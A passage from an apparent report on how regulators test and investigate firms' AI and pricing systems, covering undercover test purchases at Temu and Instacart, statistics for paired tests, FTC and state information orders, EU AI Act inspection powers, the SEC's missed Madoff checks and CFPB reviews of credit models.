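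Economists have used test customers to investigate how often staff give bad advice and why. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained testers with different investment portfolios to US financial advisers. Some portfolios chased recent high returns, which suited advisers who earn more when clients trade, while others held cheap, well-diversified funds that didn't suit those advisers. The advisers tended to encourage clients to chase returns, and recommended expensive, actively managed funds even to clients who already had a sensible portfolio.

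Anagol, Cole and Sarkar ran a series of such experiments with life insurance agents in India, published as *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017). The agents overwhelmingly recommended policies that paid them high commissions and were worse for the customer than an available alternative. They also went along with customers' mistaken beliefs. When a new rule made agents disclose their commission on one product, they recommended other products that paid high commissions and didn't require disclosure. A regulator that checked only whether agents made the required disclosure would have thought the rule had worked.

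### Temu's risk assessment

Test purchases have also contradicted a company's written report to a regulator. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, including the risk that customers will find illegal goods. Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, submitted its first assessment in 2024.

In May 2024, BEUC, which represents 45 consumer groups across Europe, filed complaints about Temu that helped prompt an EU investigation, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. The European Commission asked Temu for information in June and October, and opened formal proceedings at the end of October. It also hired an independent testing organisation to buy products from the site.

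A "very high percentage" of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed medium to severe risks because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could choke a child. Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and it seriously underestimated how often customers would come across these products. The Commission announced the fine on 28 May 2026.

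Temu called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October the Commission accepted Temu's plan for a new assessment with "reliable metrics" and gave the company four months to produce an interim version.

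The dispute has since moved from the assessment to the safeguards. On 17 November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu was not doing enough to keep illegal products off the site. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Temu asked sellers for test reports on very few products and often did not check those it received. It classed toys and electronics as high-risk but did not prioritise them in physical checks.

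The test purchases do not show what share of all products on Temu is illegal. Suppose the testers had bought 50 chargers and 40 had failed (invented figures, since the Commission published none). That 80 percent failure rate could be applied to all of Temu's chargers only if the testers had picked the 50 at random, and it still could not be applied to other products, such as shoes. Even a random sample of all listings would not show how often customers come across illegal goods, because a few popular listings may account for most of what they see.

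The Commission could show that Temu's assessment was inadequate without knowing the rate of illegal items across the whole site. But it also concluded that EU consumers are "very likely" to encounter illegal items. It supported this conclusion with the testers' results and data from customs and product-safety authorities. However, the authorities' data covered the same categories that the testers had chosen.

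### Scripted accounts and volunteers

An undercover test of an AI system can use real people or programs that imitate them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), written about social media platforms, describes both. In a *sock-puppet audit*, programs pose as users and record what the platform shows them. In a *crowd-sourced audit*, real users report what they see or install a tool that collects it automatically.

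A program could hold hundreds of conversations about faulty sofas with the furniture shop's chatbot in an afternoon. Another language model could play the customer and reply to whatever the chatbot writes, although somebody should read a sample of the transcripts to check that the simulated customer followed its instructions.

Personalisation makes scripted accounts less useful. A new account with no purchases may get a new customer's discount or the default ranking. Testers can build up a history by browsing and buying for several weeks, but as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, the result is at best a substitute for a real person's experience. Volunteers bring real histories, but people who volunteer to investigate a company may not resemble its other customers. A regulator that suspects personalisation probably needs volunteers to show whether real customers get different results,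 and scripted accounts to find out which difference between customers causes this.

### What volunteers found at Instacart

In September 2025 Consumer Reports and two campaigning organisations, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested whether customers of Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform, were seeing different prices for the same food. In 2022 Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software uses AI to run price experiments for retailers.

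Volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time. They sent in screenshots without buying anything. Everyone chose pickup or entered the store's own address for delivery, which kept delivery costs out of the comparison. To check whether location explained the differences, 14 people did a similar test together in a conference room and got similar results.

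Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 people took part and 193 submissions were complete enough to use. Across five stores, 74 percent of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The largest gaps were 23 percent, and basket totals varied by about 7 percent on average. In some cases everyone paid the same price but saw different "original" prices crossed out, so the discount looked bigger to some shoppers.

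The groups estimated that the variation could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7 percent of Instacart's figure for such a household's grocery spending. But that is the difference between consistently getting the most expensive basket and consistently getting the cheapest. Instacart says it assigns customers at random to short experiments. If so, few households would keep getting the most expensive basket.

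The researchers also compared prices by age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. This is only weak evidence against personalised pricing, because the sample was small, the volunteers were not representative, and the researchers had collected no shopping history at the Safeway stores.

In reply, Instacart stated that retailers "set and control their prices" on its platform. Target said that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be. Screenshots alone could not have shown who was setting the price. On 22 December 2025 Instacart announced that it was ending the price-testing programme, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested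 how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

### Paired tests

A regulator can use paired tests to find out whether a system treats some people worse. For example, two people might ask a lender for the same loan with the same income and debts but different postcodes. Such pairs are easier to build for AI systems than they were when testers had to visit a bank branch, because two written applications can match word for word. The applications still have to match in everything else the system can read, perhaps including the type of phone used to apply. A name that suggests a person's race may also suggest their age or class.

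Instacart's price experiments show why testing with a single pair of shoppers proves nothing. At a Safeway in Seattle, volunteers saw four prices for the same box of crackers, in shares of 8, 8, 22 and 62 percent. If Instacart assigned the prices at random, the chance that two shoppers would see the same price is the sum of the squares of those shares, or about 45 percent. About 55 percent of pairs would therefore see different prices even if the two shoppers were identical. A reporter who sent in one man and one woman would probably have reported sex discrimination if their prices differed, or no discrimination if they matched.

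A regulator can separate a pattern from this kind of noise by sending many pairs. Suppose (again with invented figures) that it sends 200 matched pairs to a lender, and the lender treats both applicants alike in 170 of them. In 22 pairs the lender refuses only the applicant from the poorer postcode, and in 8 it refuses only the other applicant. The refusal rate is therefore 7 percentage points higher for applicants from poorer postcodes, since (22 − 8) / 200 = 0.07.

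Only the 30 pairs that the lender split provide evidence. If postcode made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way. A result of 22 to 8 or more uneven would then occur only about 1.6 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It also helps to send some identical pairs, to measure how much the system varies on its own.

### How many conversations are enough

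A regulator may want to find out whether the furniture shop's chatbot ever fails to mention refunds. If it fails in 1 percent of conversations, each test has a 99 percent chance of missing the problem. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

so about 299 conversations give a 95 percent chance of catching it. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations, the regulator would need about 3,000.

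Comparing two groups takes more tests than people tend to expect. Suppose the chatbot fails 10 percent of customers who write fluent English and 20 percent of those who don't. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (statisticians call this 80 percent *power*), with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the regulator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

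conversations in each group. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the power. If the rates were 10 and 12 percent, the regulator would need more than 3,800 in each group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

The same formula suggests that the Instacart comparison could rule out little. If the 193 volunteers had split evenly into two groups of about 96, the researchers would have missed a rise in a rate from 10 to 20 percent about half the time. They compared average prices instead of rates, so this is only a rough guide.

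These formulas assume that the conversations are independent. A tester who types the same sentence 299 times learns very little about how the chatbot responds to customers who word it differently. The correction for similar lenders that share a provider also applies here. If the regulator writes 30 versions of the complaint and runs each 10 times, and the results for each version are moderately correlated (ρ = 0.5), the 300 conversations give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent ones. Writing more versions is usually a better use of time than repeating the old ones.

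Holding more conversations with one firm's chatbot doesn't reveal anything about other firms. Suppose a regulator holds 1,000 varied conversations with a furniture shop's chatbot and finds 20 failures. It then knows that shop's failure rate quite precisely, at 2 percent, give or take about 0.9 points, but it has sampled only one shop. Another shop may rent the same model but have given it different instructions and connected it to a different returns policy, and its chatbot may never mention refunds.

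The regulator could instead hold 20 conversations with each of 50 shops chosen at random. It would then have an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one failure at a shop whose chatbot fails 10 percent of the time, but only an 18 percent chance if the chatbot fails 1 percent of the time. This is a good way to find serious problems across an industry, but 20 conversations are too few to clear any individual shop.

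### What test customers cannot reach

Testers can use a chatbot without proving who they are, but a bank has to verify its customers' identities. In the EBA exercise, people who asked in branches about opening an account had to provide identity documents, and many institutions also asked for payslips, work contracts or bank statements. An invented applicant has none of these documents. Real people can use their own, but then the regulator can't create two applicants who differ in only one respect.

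A formal application for credit also usually leaves a record of the lender's search on the applicant's credit file, where other lenders can see it and may count it against them. This is unfair to the tester and spoils the test, because the tester looks riskier to lenders by the tenth application than at the first. Many lenders will give a provisional quote without leaving a mark, but the system that produces the quote may not be the one that makes the final decision. A regulator could ask a credit bureau to create files for fictional people, if the law allows it and few people at the bureau know.

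Many websites forbid fake accounts in their terms of use and close those they find. In the United States, researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination worried that creating fake profiles could be a crime. A federal court in Washington decided in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking a website's terms in this way does not violate the federal law against computer hacking, but the site can still close the accounts. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends giving regulators explicit power to use such methods and to penalise platforms that deliberately disrupt independent audits. A firm that recognises a test account can also leave it open and treat it better than ordinary accounts.

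Tests of hiring tools have further drawbacks. Every fictional applicant takes up a recruiter's time and might push a real candidate off the shortlist. The tester sees only an invitation or a rejection, which may reflect the software's ranking, the recruiter's opinion of that ranking, or a vacancy that had already closed.

Many of the most important decisions cannot be seen from outside. Test applicants at the lender whose staff confirm the AI system's refusals in bulk would receive letters but not learn whether anyone had reviewed their files. If forty of them applied at different times and all heard back within the same minute, the regulator would have good reason to be suspicious, though the lender might have reviewed each file properly and sent the letters in one batch.

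Instacart's prices raise a similar problem. The volunteers showed that people were paying different amounts, but not why, and screenshots cannot verify Instacart's assurance that it uses no personal data to set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices.

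## Ordering firms to produce answers and records

To learn how Instacart set its prices, a regulator has to ask the company, and an *information order* obliges the company to answer. The regulator still relies on the company to search its own files and describe what it finds. Orders therefore work better on a manager who knows the truth and fears the penalty for lying than on one who has never looked at how staff use the system.

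### Studies of a whole market

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to file reports or answer written questions about their organisation, conduct, practices and management. The FTC doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking the law to issue an order. It can use the answers to study a market and publish parts of what it learns, as long as it protects trade secrets.

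The law, as given in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, Commerce and Trade*, exempts banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and some transport companies. The FTC could therefore send an order to an online lender without a bank licence, and to the company that built its credit model. If the lender were a national bank, the Comptroller's examiners would have to ask the questions instead.

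A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the order. If the FTC refuses and the company still doesn't answer, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the order. According to the statute's text on GovInfo, a company that still hasn't complied thirty days after a warning owes $100 a day, an amount the FTC now raises for inflation. Anyone who wilfully makes a false statement in a report faces a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three years in prison, or both.

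These fines are trivial for a large company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. However, a prosecutor has to prove that the falsehood was wilful. A head of compliance who wrongly but sincerely says that staff follow a review policy has committed no crime, and a firm that counts a click as a "review" has a good defence.

### What pricing companies told the FTC

In July 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to eight companies that sell pricing software or advice. It wanted to know about "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to decide what to charge a particular person or group. In January 2025 its staff published early findings based on documents from six of the eight: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS.

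The orders required each company to list its clients. Using documents from only six providers, the FTC (2025) counted at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothes shops, car rental companies and online casinos. But not all of them personalised prices. Some of the tools set one price for a whole store or group of stores, and some were for businesses that sell to other businesses.

Several of the companies said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several said their tools increased profit margins by 1 to 4 percent. Those figures come from the companies' own documents and marketing, and the FTC did not measure the effects.

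The tools can collect detailed data, such as whether a shopper highlighted a product's name with the mouse or how much of a video they watched. In one of the FTC document's examples, all of which are hypothetical, a retailer infers from an order of infant formula with fast delivery that the shopper is a rushed parent who may care less about price. FTC staff did not report that any retailer had done this. Some companies objected that their tools weren't designed or used to set individual prices. The documents did not fully explain how the software drew some of its inferences.

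I think the main weakness was the choice of recipients. The providers knew what their software could do, but their clients chose how to use it and often supplied the customer data. To find out what shoppers were charged and why, the FTC had to ask the companies that charged them. Its October 2026 order to Instacart and eight others is a step toward that.

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, had voted for the study but opposed publishing the early findings. He argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that companies may cooperate less if they fear that the agency will release damaging information before they have finished submitting their data. This worry is reasonable because a company can comply grudgingly even with a compulsory order. But the companies had already provided "varying amounts of information" before the FTC published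 anything, so early publication cannot explain that variation.

A slow inquiry may also publish its full findings too late to inform new laws and policies. In August 2026, more than two years after the orders, the FTC had still not released the full report, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). By then New York, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey had passed laws on personalised pricing. The same month, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would tell sellers to disclose when a price is personalised, on what basis and with what kinds of data.

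### The 2025 orders on companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, enforce their own age limits, make money from engagement, and use personal information from conversations (FTC, 2025). Most of these companies are both provider and deployer, so they can't blame a supplier for gaps in their answers.

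Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had pressed for the study partly because employees might have warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users. Test customers could not have found such warnings, but an order can bring them out if it asks for the messages themselves. A company that only has to describe its safety process may leave the warnings out.

By December 2026 the FTC had apparently published no findings from these orders. An earlier 6(b) study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers took about a year, and the FTC (2025) released the staff report in January 2025. AI companies may replace a model several times in that period, so a published study will often describe systems that are no longer in use.

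The partnerships study had five recipients, the chatbot study seven, the pricing study eight and the October 2026 order nine. The FTC probably kept each number below ten deliberately, because at ten it would have needed White House approval. The seven companies in the chatbot study were not a random sample, so their answers are weak evidence about the many smaller companion apps.

### Demands aimed at a suspected violation

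When the FTC suspects that a company has broken consumer protection law, it can issue a *civil investigative demand*, much like a subpoena. The commissioners first pass a resolution authorising such demands, and any one commissioner can then sign a demand (GovInfo, 2024). In 2023 they passed a blanket resolution for products that use AI or claim to, so staff no longer need a new resolution for each AI case. New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services* says the resolution was meant to make these demands easier to issue.

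The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone it believes has relevant information, not just the suspect. In a case about a lender, for example, it could also question the provider of the credit model. These demands can require documents, testimony and written answers, and can reach companies abroad, according to an older FTC overview.

A recipient can petition the FTC to cancel or limit the demand. When Leader Automotive Group, a car dealer, did this, the FTC refused and then asked a federal court to enforce the demand, as documents collected by Cole, Kraver and Nash (2025) show. A company that disobeys the court's order risks punishment for contempt. Companies must answer written questions under oath, and knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency can carry up to five years in prison.

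The most prominent recent demands went to AI providers. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than fifty pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

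The request for marketing materials lets investigators compare what a company told customers with what its own records show. In an earlier demand, the FTC also asked OpenAI for every public statement about its products' accuracy and any research on what consumers understood, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. FTC investigations are generally nonpublic, so outsiders often learn what a demand revealed only if the agency brings a case.

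### State attorneys general

US states can also investigate companies under their own consumer protection laws, and most of their AI cases rely on those older laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are particularly interested in companies that overstate what their products can do or market them as replacements for doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general requested information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics in June 2026, and that the company said it was cooperating. The replies are not public. In October a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

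Pieces Technologies, the subject of a narrower Texas investigation in 2024, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. It advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. The Texas attorney general investigated how the company had arrived at that figure and alleged that it was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain its measurements to customers. The hospitals were the deployers, and if a regulator had asked them about accuracy, they would probably have repeated the advertised number.

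Texas has since adopted the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a few practices, including developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. After receiving a complaint through an official website, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand. The attorney general can use it to ask a developer or deployer for a "high-level description" of the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, the type of data used to train it, its performance metrics, its known limitations and its monitoring arrangements.

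The attorney general can use this power only after a complaint, which may never come. A lender with a good policy and a bad practice can also supply a high-level description without lying or revealing the bad practice. The attorney general can get further by using the law's last item, which covers any other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. Even a deployer that is caught may pay nothing, because a violator has sixty days to fix the problem before the state can sue.

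### What European authorities can demand

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can ask the largest online platforms for information by simple request or by binding decision. A platform can be fined for ignoring a decision but not a simple request, and if it objects to a decision, it has to challenge it in the EU's courts. In either case, a platform that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 1 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. The Commission sent Temu requests for information before opening its case against the company.

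Banks, employers and shops mostly fall outside that law. Under the AI Act, national *market surveillance authorities* supervise them, and for a regulated bank this is normally its existing financial supervisor. The authorities' basic powers come from Regulation 2019/1020, which the EU wrote for ordinary products such as toys and machinery. Article 74 of the AI Act extends it to AI systems and their deployers. An authority can

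- demand documents, technical specifications and data
- open an investigation on its own initiative
- enter business premises and inspect them without notice
- buy a product under a cover identity, test it and reverse-engineer it.

The AI Act allows authorities to carry out some of this work remotely. A cover identity helps an authority examine a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to, but not a bank's internal credit model, which the public can't buy. How a firm can resist depends partly on national law, since some countries require the authority to get a court's permission before entering premises.

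Providers of high-risk systems, such as most hiring and credit-scoring tools, must also give authorities full access to their documentation and their training, validation and testing datasets. Authorities can get access to source code only if they give reasons for wanting it, need it to assess whether the system complies, and have already found that tests based on the data and documents were insufficient.

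The Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for a small firm), for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Authorities consider intent when they set the amount, but the Act does not require intent for a fine. The fine can therefore apply to a lender that gave a wrong answer because it never checked, unlike the American penalty for wilful falsehood.

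### Which duties apply, and from when

An authority that wants to use these powers on a lender today has few AI Act duties to enforce. The Act's bans, for example on most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2025, but the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to hiring and credit tools, and the later one to AI built into products such as machinery. Until then, data protection authorities may be better placed to investigate, because the EU's general data protection law already lets them order a firm to hand over information and give access to personal data and premises.

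From December 2027, employers and lenders that use a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the system performs, and tell applicants that they are using it. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. A provider that controls the logs has a similar duty. Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

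This duty will make information orders more productive, but it leaves out many uses of AI. Setting prices is high-risk only in life and health insurance, and answering customers' complaints is not high-risk, so the furniture shop in the earlier example would have no duty to keep its chatbot's transcripts. Similarly, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not necessarily class AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as high-risk.

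The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. It requires a record of who verified the result for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, but not for systems used in credit or hiring. The lender that confirms refusals in bulk could keep every log the law requires without recording whether anyone opened the files.

Six months is also a short time to keep records. If an applicant learns eight months later that the lender treated her differently, the evidence may be gone unless financial rules require the lender to keep it longer.

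### Data without the running model

Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives authorities access to the datasets behind a high-risk system, but it does not mention the trained model itself. Elsewhere, the Act explicitly allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to evaluate it. An authority might argue that its general power to demand technical information covers a lender's model, but the lender could contest that.

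Training data shows what a model learned from, but two models trained on the same data can treat the same applicant differently. The data also omits the lender's cut-off score and the changes its staff made after installation.

Auditors who can't access a model often study a *mimic*, a second model trained to reproduce the first one's decisions. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) show that the explanation of those decisions can change with the choice of mimic. If a regulator's mimic suggests that a lender's model penalises young applicants, the lender can build another that suggests something else, and neither side can settle the matter without the original model.

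Their alternative works from recorded cases alone. It estimates how much each fact about an applicant helps an outsider to predict the system's decision:

decision ≈ F(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + G)

Each x is a fact, such as income or age, and each f is how much knowing that fact should change the prediction. G is the best guess with no facts, and F turns the total into a probability. While fitting the formula, the software repeatedly hides a random selection of facts, so that each f is still informative when other facts are missing. A regulator could include facts that the lender never gave the model, such as the ethnic make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood, to see whether they predict refusals.

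The method shows what predicts a decision, which may differ from what caused it. If the model relies on income, and income varies by neighbourhood, neighbourhood may look important even though the model never used it. The method also requires the system's actual decisions, which are in the decision log rather than the training data. An authority that exercises only its right to the datasets therefore could not use the method.

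### An order that is hard to answer evasively

Suppose a regulator asks the lender from the start of this account, "Do you use human review?" The lender may say yes, and even believe it, whether or not human review actually happens, so the regulator learns nothing from the answer.

Regulators can write a better order by avoiding the word "review", requesting records of what people and software did, and asking the provider about the same events.

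| Subject | What to demand from the lender | What to demand from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | For every application in a fixed period, the system's output and the final decision, with total and reviewer-by-reviewer counts of cases where they differed | The number of applications it scored and billed for, and any decisions its software recorded |
| Review times | When each reviewer opened the file and when they confirmed the result | The same times, if reviewers work in its software |
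| Versions | Every version, cut-off score and setting, with dates and the name of whoever approved the change | Release dates, default settings and the changes this customer made |
| Instructions | The full text of any written instructions to the model, including earlier drafts that went live | Standard instructions it supplied or added |
| Tests | All results, including those for versions the lender rejected | Its own test results, and the warnings it sent to customers |

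Suppose the lender replies that its system recommended refusing 4,000 applicants in six months and that staff overruled it 10 times, or 0.25 percent of the time (the figures in this example are invented). Staff may have read the files and rarely disagreed with a good model, or they may not have read them. But if half the files were open for four seconds or less, staff can't have read much of those.

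The lender might instead say that it has no record of opening times and that a review usually takes ten minutes. At that rate, 4,000 reviews would take about 667 hours. If staff rotas show that the reviewers worked only 200 hours in total, the estimate is wrong.

The provider's figures can reveal cases the lender left out. If the lender reports 12,000 scored applications and the provider billed it for 15,000, some of the extra 3,000 may be tests or repeat scores. Others may be people the system rejected so early that the lender did not count them as applicants. The regulator should send both orders on the same day, so that neither company can adjust its answer to fit the other's. For AI agents, the regulator may need to send a third order. Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish the company that makes the underlying model from the one that builds the system around it, and each may know things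 the other doesn't.

The definitions in an order need the most care. The FTC's pricing orders covered any product that is "used, has been used, or has been marketed for use" to set prices for individual consumers, alone or in combination with other products. A company therefore could not exclude a tool because it had stopped using it, or because the tool worked only with someone else's software. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the orders also demanded every study of the tools' effects on consumers, prices, sales or revenue. This makes it harder for a company to submit only the favorable studies.

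If a requested record does not exist, the order should require the firm to state whether it ever did and, if so, who deleted it and who else might have a copy. The firm should also have to list any system it left out of its reply and explain why. A named manager should describe how the firm searched for the records and sign the reply, since a signature makes it harder to claim later that nobody was responsible. The order should also tell the firm to stop deleting relevant logs immediately.

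A detailed order can cause delay, because a firm can object more credibly to fifty pages of demands than to two, and months of negotiation may follow. The regulator could first request the log for a single month and the version history, then ask for internal messages only if those records look wrong.

If no record contains the facts a regulator needs, it may want the firm to create one. Cohen and colleagues would let agencies order a company to run experiments on its own platform, for example to measure how a screen design influences users. The lender could run a similar experiment in which reviewers decide a random half of its applications without seeing the system's recommendation. If they refused 25 percent of those applicants but 40 percent of the others, the recommendation would be affecting many decisions, regardless of the lender's policy on human judgement. Few regulators clearly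 have the power to order this today, and the lender's staff would know they were in an experiment.

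## Examining the firm and re-running its decisions

In an examination, officials look for themselves instead of relying on the firm's answers to an order. They decide what to examine, interview the people who run the process, and trace individual cases. They then confirm the results with someone outside the firm, report their findings, and return later to see what the firm has done about them. Without that outside confirmation, they can miss even a very large fraud.

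### How the SEC missed Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker, told investors that he earned them steady returns by trading shares and options. The trades were fictitious, and he used other investors' money to pay those who withdrew, until he confessed in December 2008. By then the SEC had received six substantive complaints about him and carried out three examinations and two investigations, according to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), by the agency's then inspector general.

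The mistakes began with the choice of what to examine. In May 2003 a hedge fund manager told the SEC that Madoff's reported options trades did not fit the volume on the exchange where he supposedly made them. Examiners in Washington took more than six months to start, and then looked mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades for its own benefit just ahead of a customer's large order. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), prepared by outside consultants, attributes this focus to the examiners' speciality, since the complaint had not mentioned front-running. In 2005 the New York office opened an almost identical examination, with no written plan. Neither office knew about the other's work until Madoff mentioned it.

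In interviews, Madoff told the New York examiners that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, and then "closer to 15". When an examiner wondered who was on the other side of his options trades, Madoff said he had stopped using options, which contradicted the emails that had prompted the examination. The examiners noticed several such contradictions, but either let them go or asked Madoff to explain them. They would have done better to ask other people. At the lender that confirms refusals in bulk, for example, an examiner could sit beside a clerk and watch them process the next ten real files.

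Transaction testing based only on Madoff's records would not have been enough. The examiners could have traced a trade from a client's statement to his internal files and found that the two agreed, because he had forged both. As one senior examiner told the inspector general, somebody who is stealing investors' money will not hesitate to create false records (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2009).

A request to the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps a central record of the shares that US brokers hold, would have exposed Madoff. The SEC came close several times. In 1992 examiners got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC. For the 2004 examination, staff drafted a request for trading data to the brokers' self-regulatory body, but did not send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2005 an official asked Barclays, the bank through which Madoff claimed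 to clear trades, about his account. Barclays replied that it had seen no recent transactions there. It also pointed to an affiliate that dealt with Madoff too, but nobody contacted that affiliate.

In May 2006 Madoff gave SEC investigators his DTC account number while testifying. ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* recounts that he assumed they would call DTC on Monday morning and it would be "game over", but they didn't call.

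The inspector general's consultants later made the comparison themselves for 14 large US stocks on a single day, 26 January 2005. Madoff's trade confirmations to one client fund showed 35,682,300 shares of them. DTC's records showed that his firm held 90,200, about one four-hundredth as many, and most of those probably belonged to a separate and apparently genuine part of his business.

The consultants' task was easier because they knew what they were looking for. They could not check his options trades because the data were incomplete, and his supposed government bonds would have been hard to trace because foreign institutions could have held them. But an examiner who only wanted to know whether the shares existed could have made the same comparison in 2005.

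The SEC also followed up poorly. It moved the Washington team to another project, and the team never returned to finish its examination. The New York team closed its examination without understanding how Madoff made his returns. Its members wanted to visit the funds that invested with him, but their supervisor refused, apparently fearing that the funds would withdraw their money and somebody would sue. The examinations also did some harm, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors.

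Kotz found no evidence that improper connections to Madoff had influenced the staff. The staff were inexperienced and, like the bank examiners at Wells Fargo, accepted plausible answers from management. The SEC's examination office agreed to all 37 of the consultants' recommendations, including one to check a sample of trades or balances with an outside party whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud.

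### What the CFPB's examiners did with lenders' models

CFPB examiners worked with data scientists, economists and lawyers to test the credit scoring models used by credit card and car lenders, rather than only asking the lenders for explanations. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes the results.

At the card lenders, the teams first compared outcomes statistically and found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared disproportionately worse than white applicants in both approvals and pricing. The teams then looked for the source of the gap and found that some scoring models contributed to it.

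Next the examiners tried to build better models, using free, publicly available software that adjusts a model to reduce differences between groups. They kept the lender's own type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well. The lenders had not searched adequately for such alternatives. The examiners told them to do so, and to document the business need that each model served.

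Some of the car lenders' models used more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had no adequate process for checking beforehand whether an input might stand in for race or another protected trait. They kept inputs that seemed to add any accuracy, without measuring how much.

US law also requires lenders to tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal. The car lenders had not checked that their method of picking reasons from a complex model produced the right ones. A lender might therefore have told an applicant that her income was too low when the refusal was mostly due to something else.

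These findings are hard for outsiders to evaluate. The CFPB did not name the lenders or publish the size of any gap, and it wrote "institutions" even where it may have meant only one. It called the alternative models "potential" and did not include the lenders' side. It did not describe any check that the models it tested were the ones the lenders used, so a lender might have misled it by supplying a different model. The document came out on the last Friday before the change of administration, according to a podcast by the law firm Troutman. Examiners were still reviewing some of the lenders' changes then, and later cuts at the Bureau make it uncertain whether they finished.

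### Live queries at Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has repeatedly inspected the delivery company Foodinho. Foodinho runs the Glovo app in Italy on a platform owned by its Spanish parent, so the deployer and the provider are part of the same group.

Inspectors first visited Foodinho in July 2019. They found that the company scored its riders and gave those with higher scores priority in booking shifts, although its privacy notice to riders did not mention any automated processing. Garante Privacy fined the company €2.6 million in June 2021, according to its *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*.

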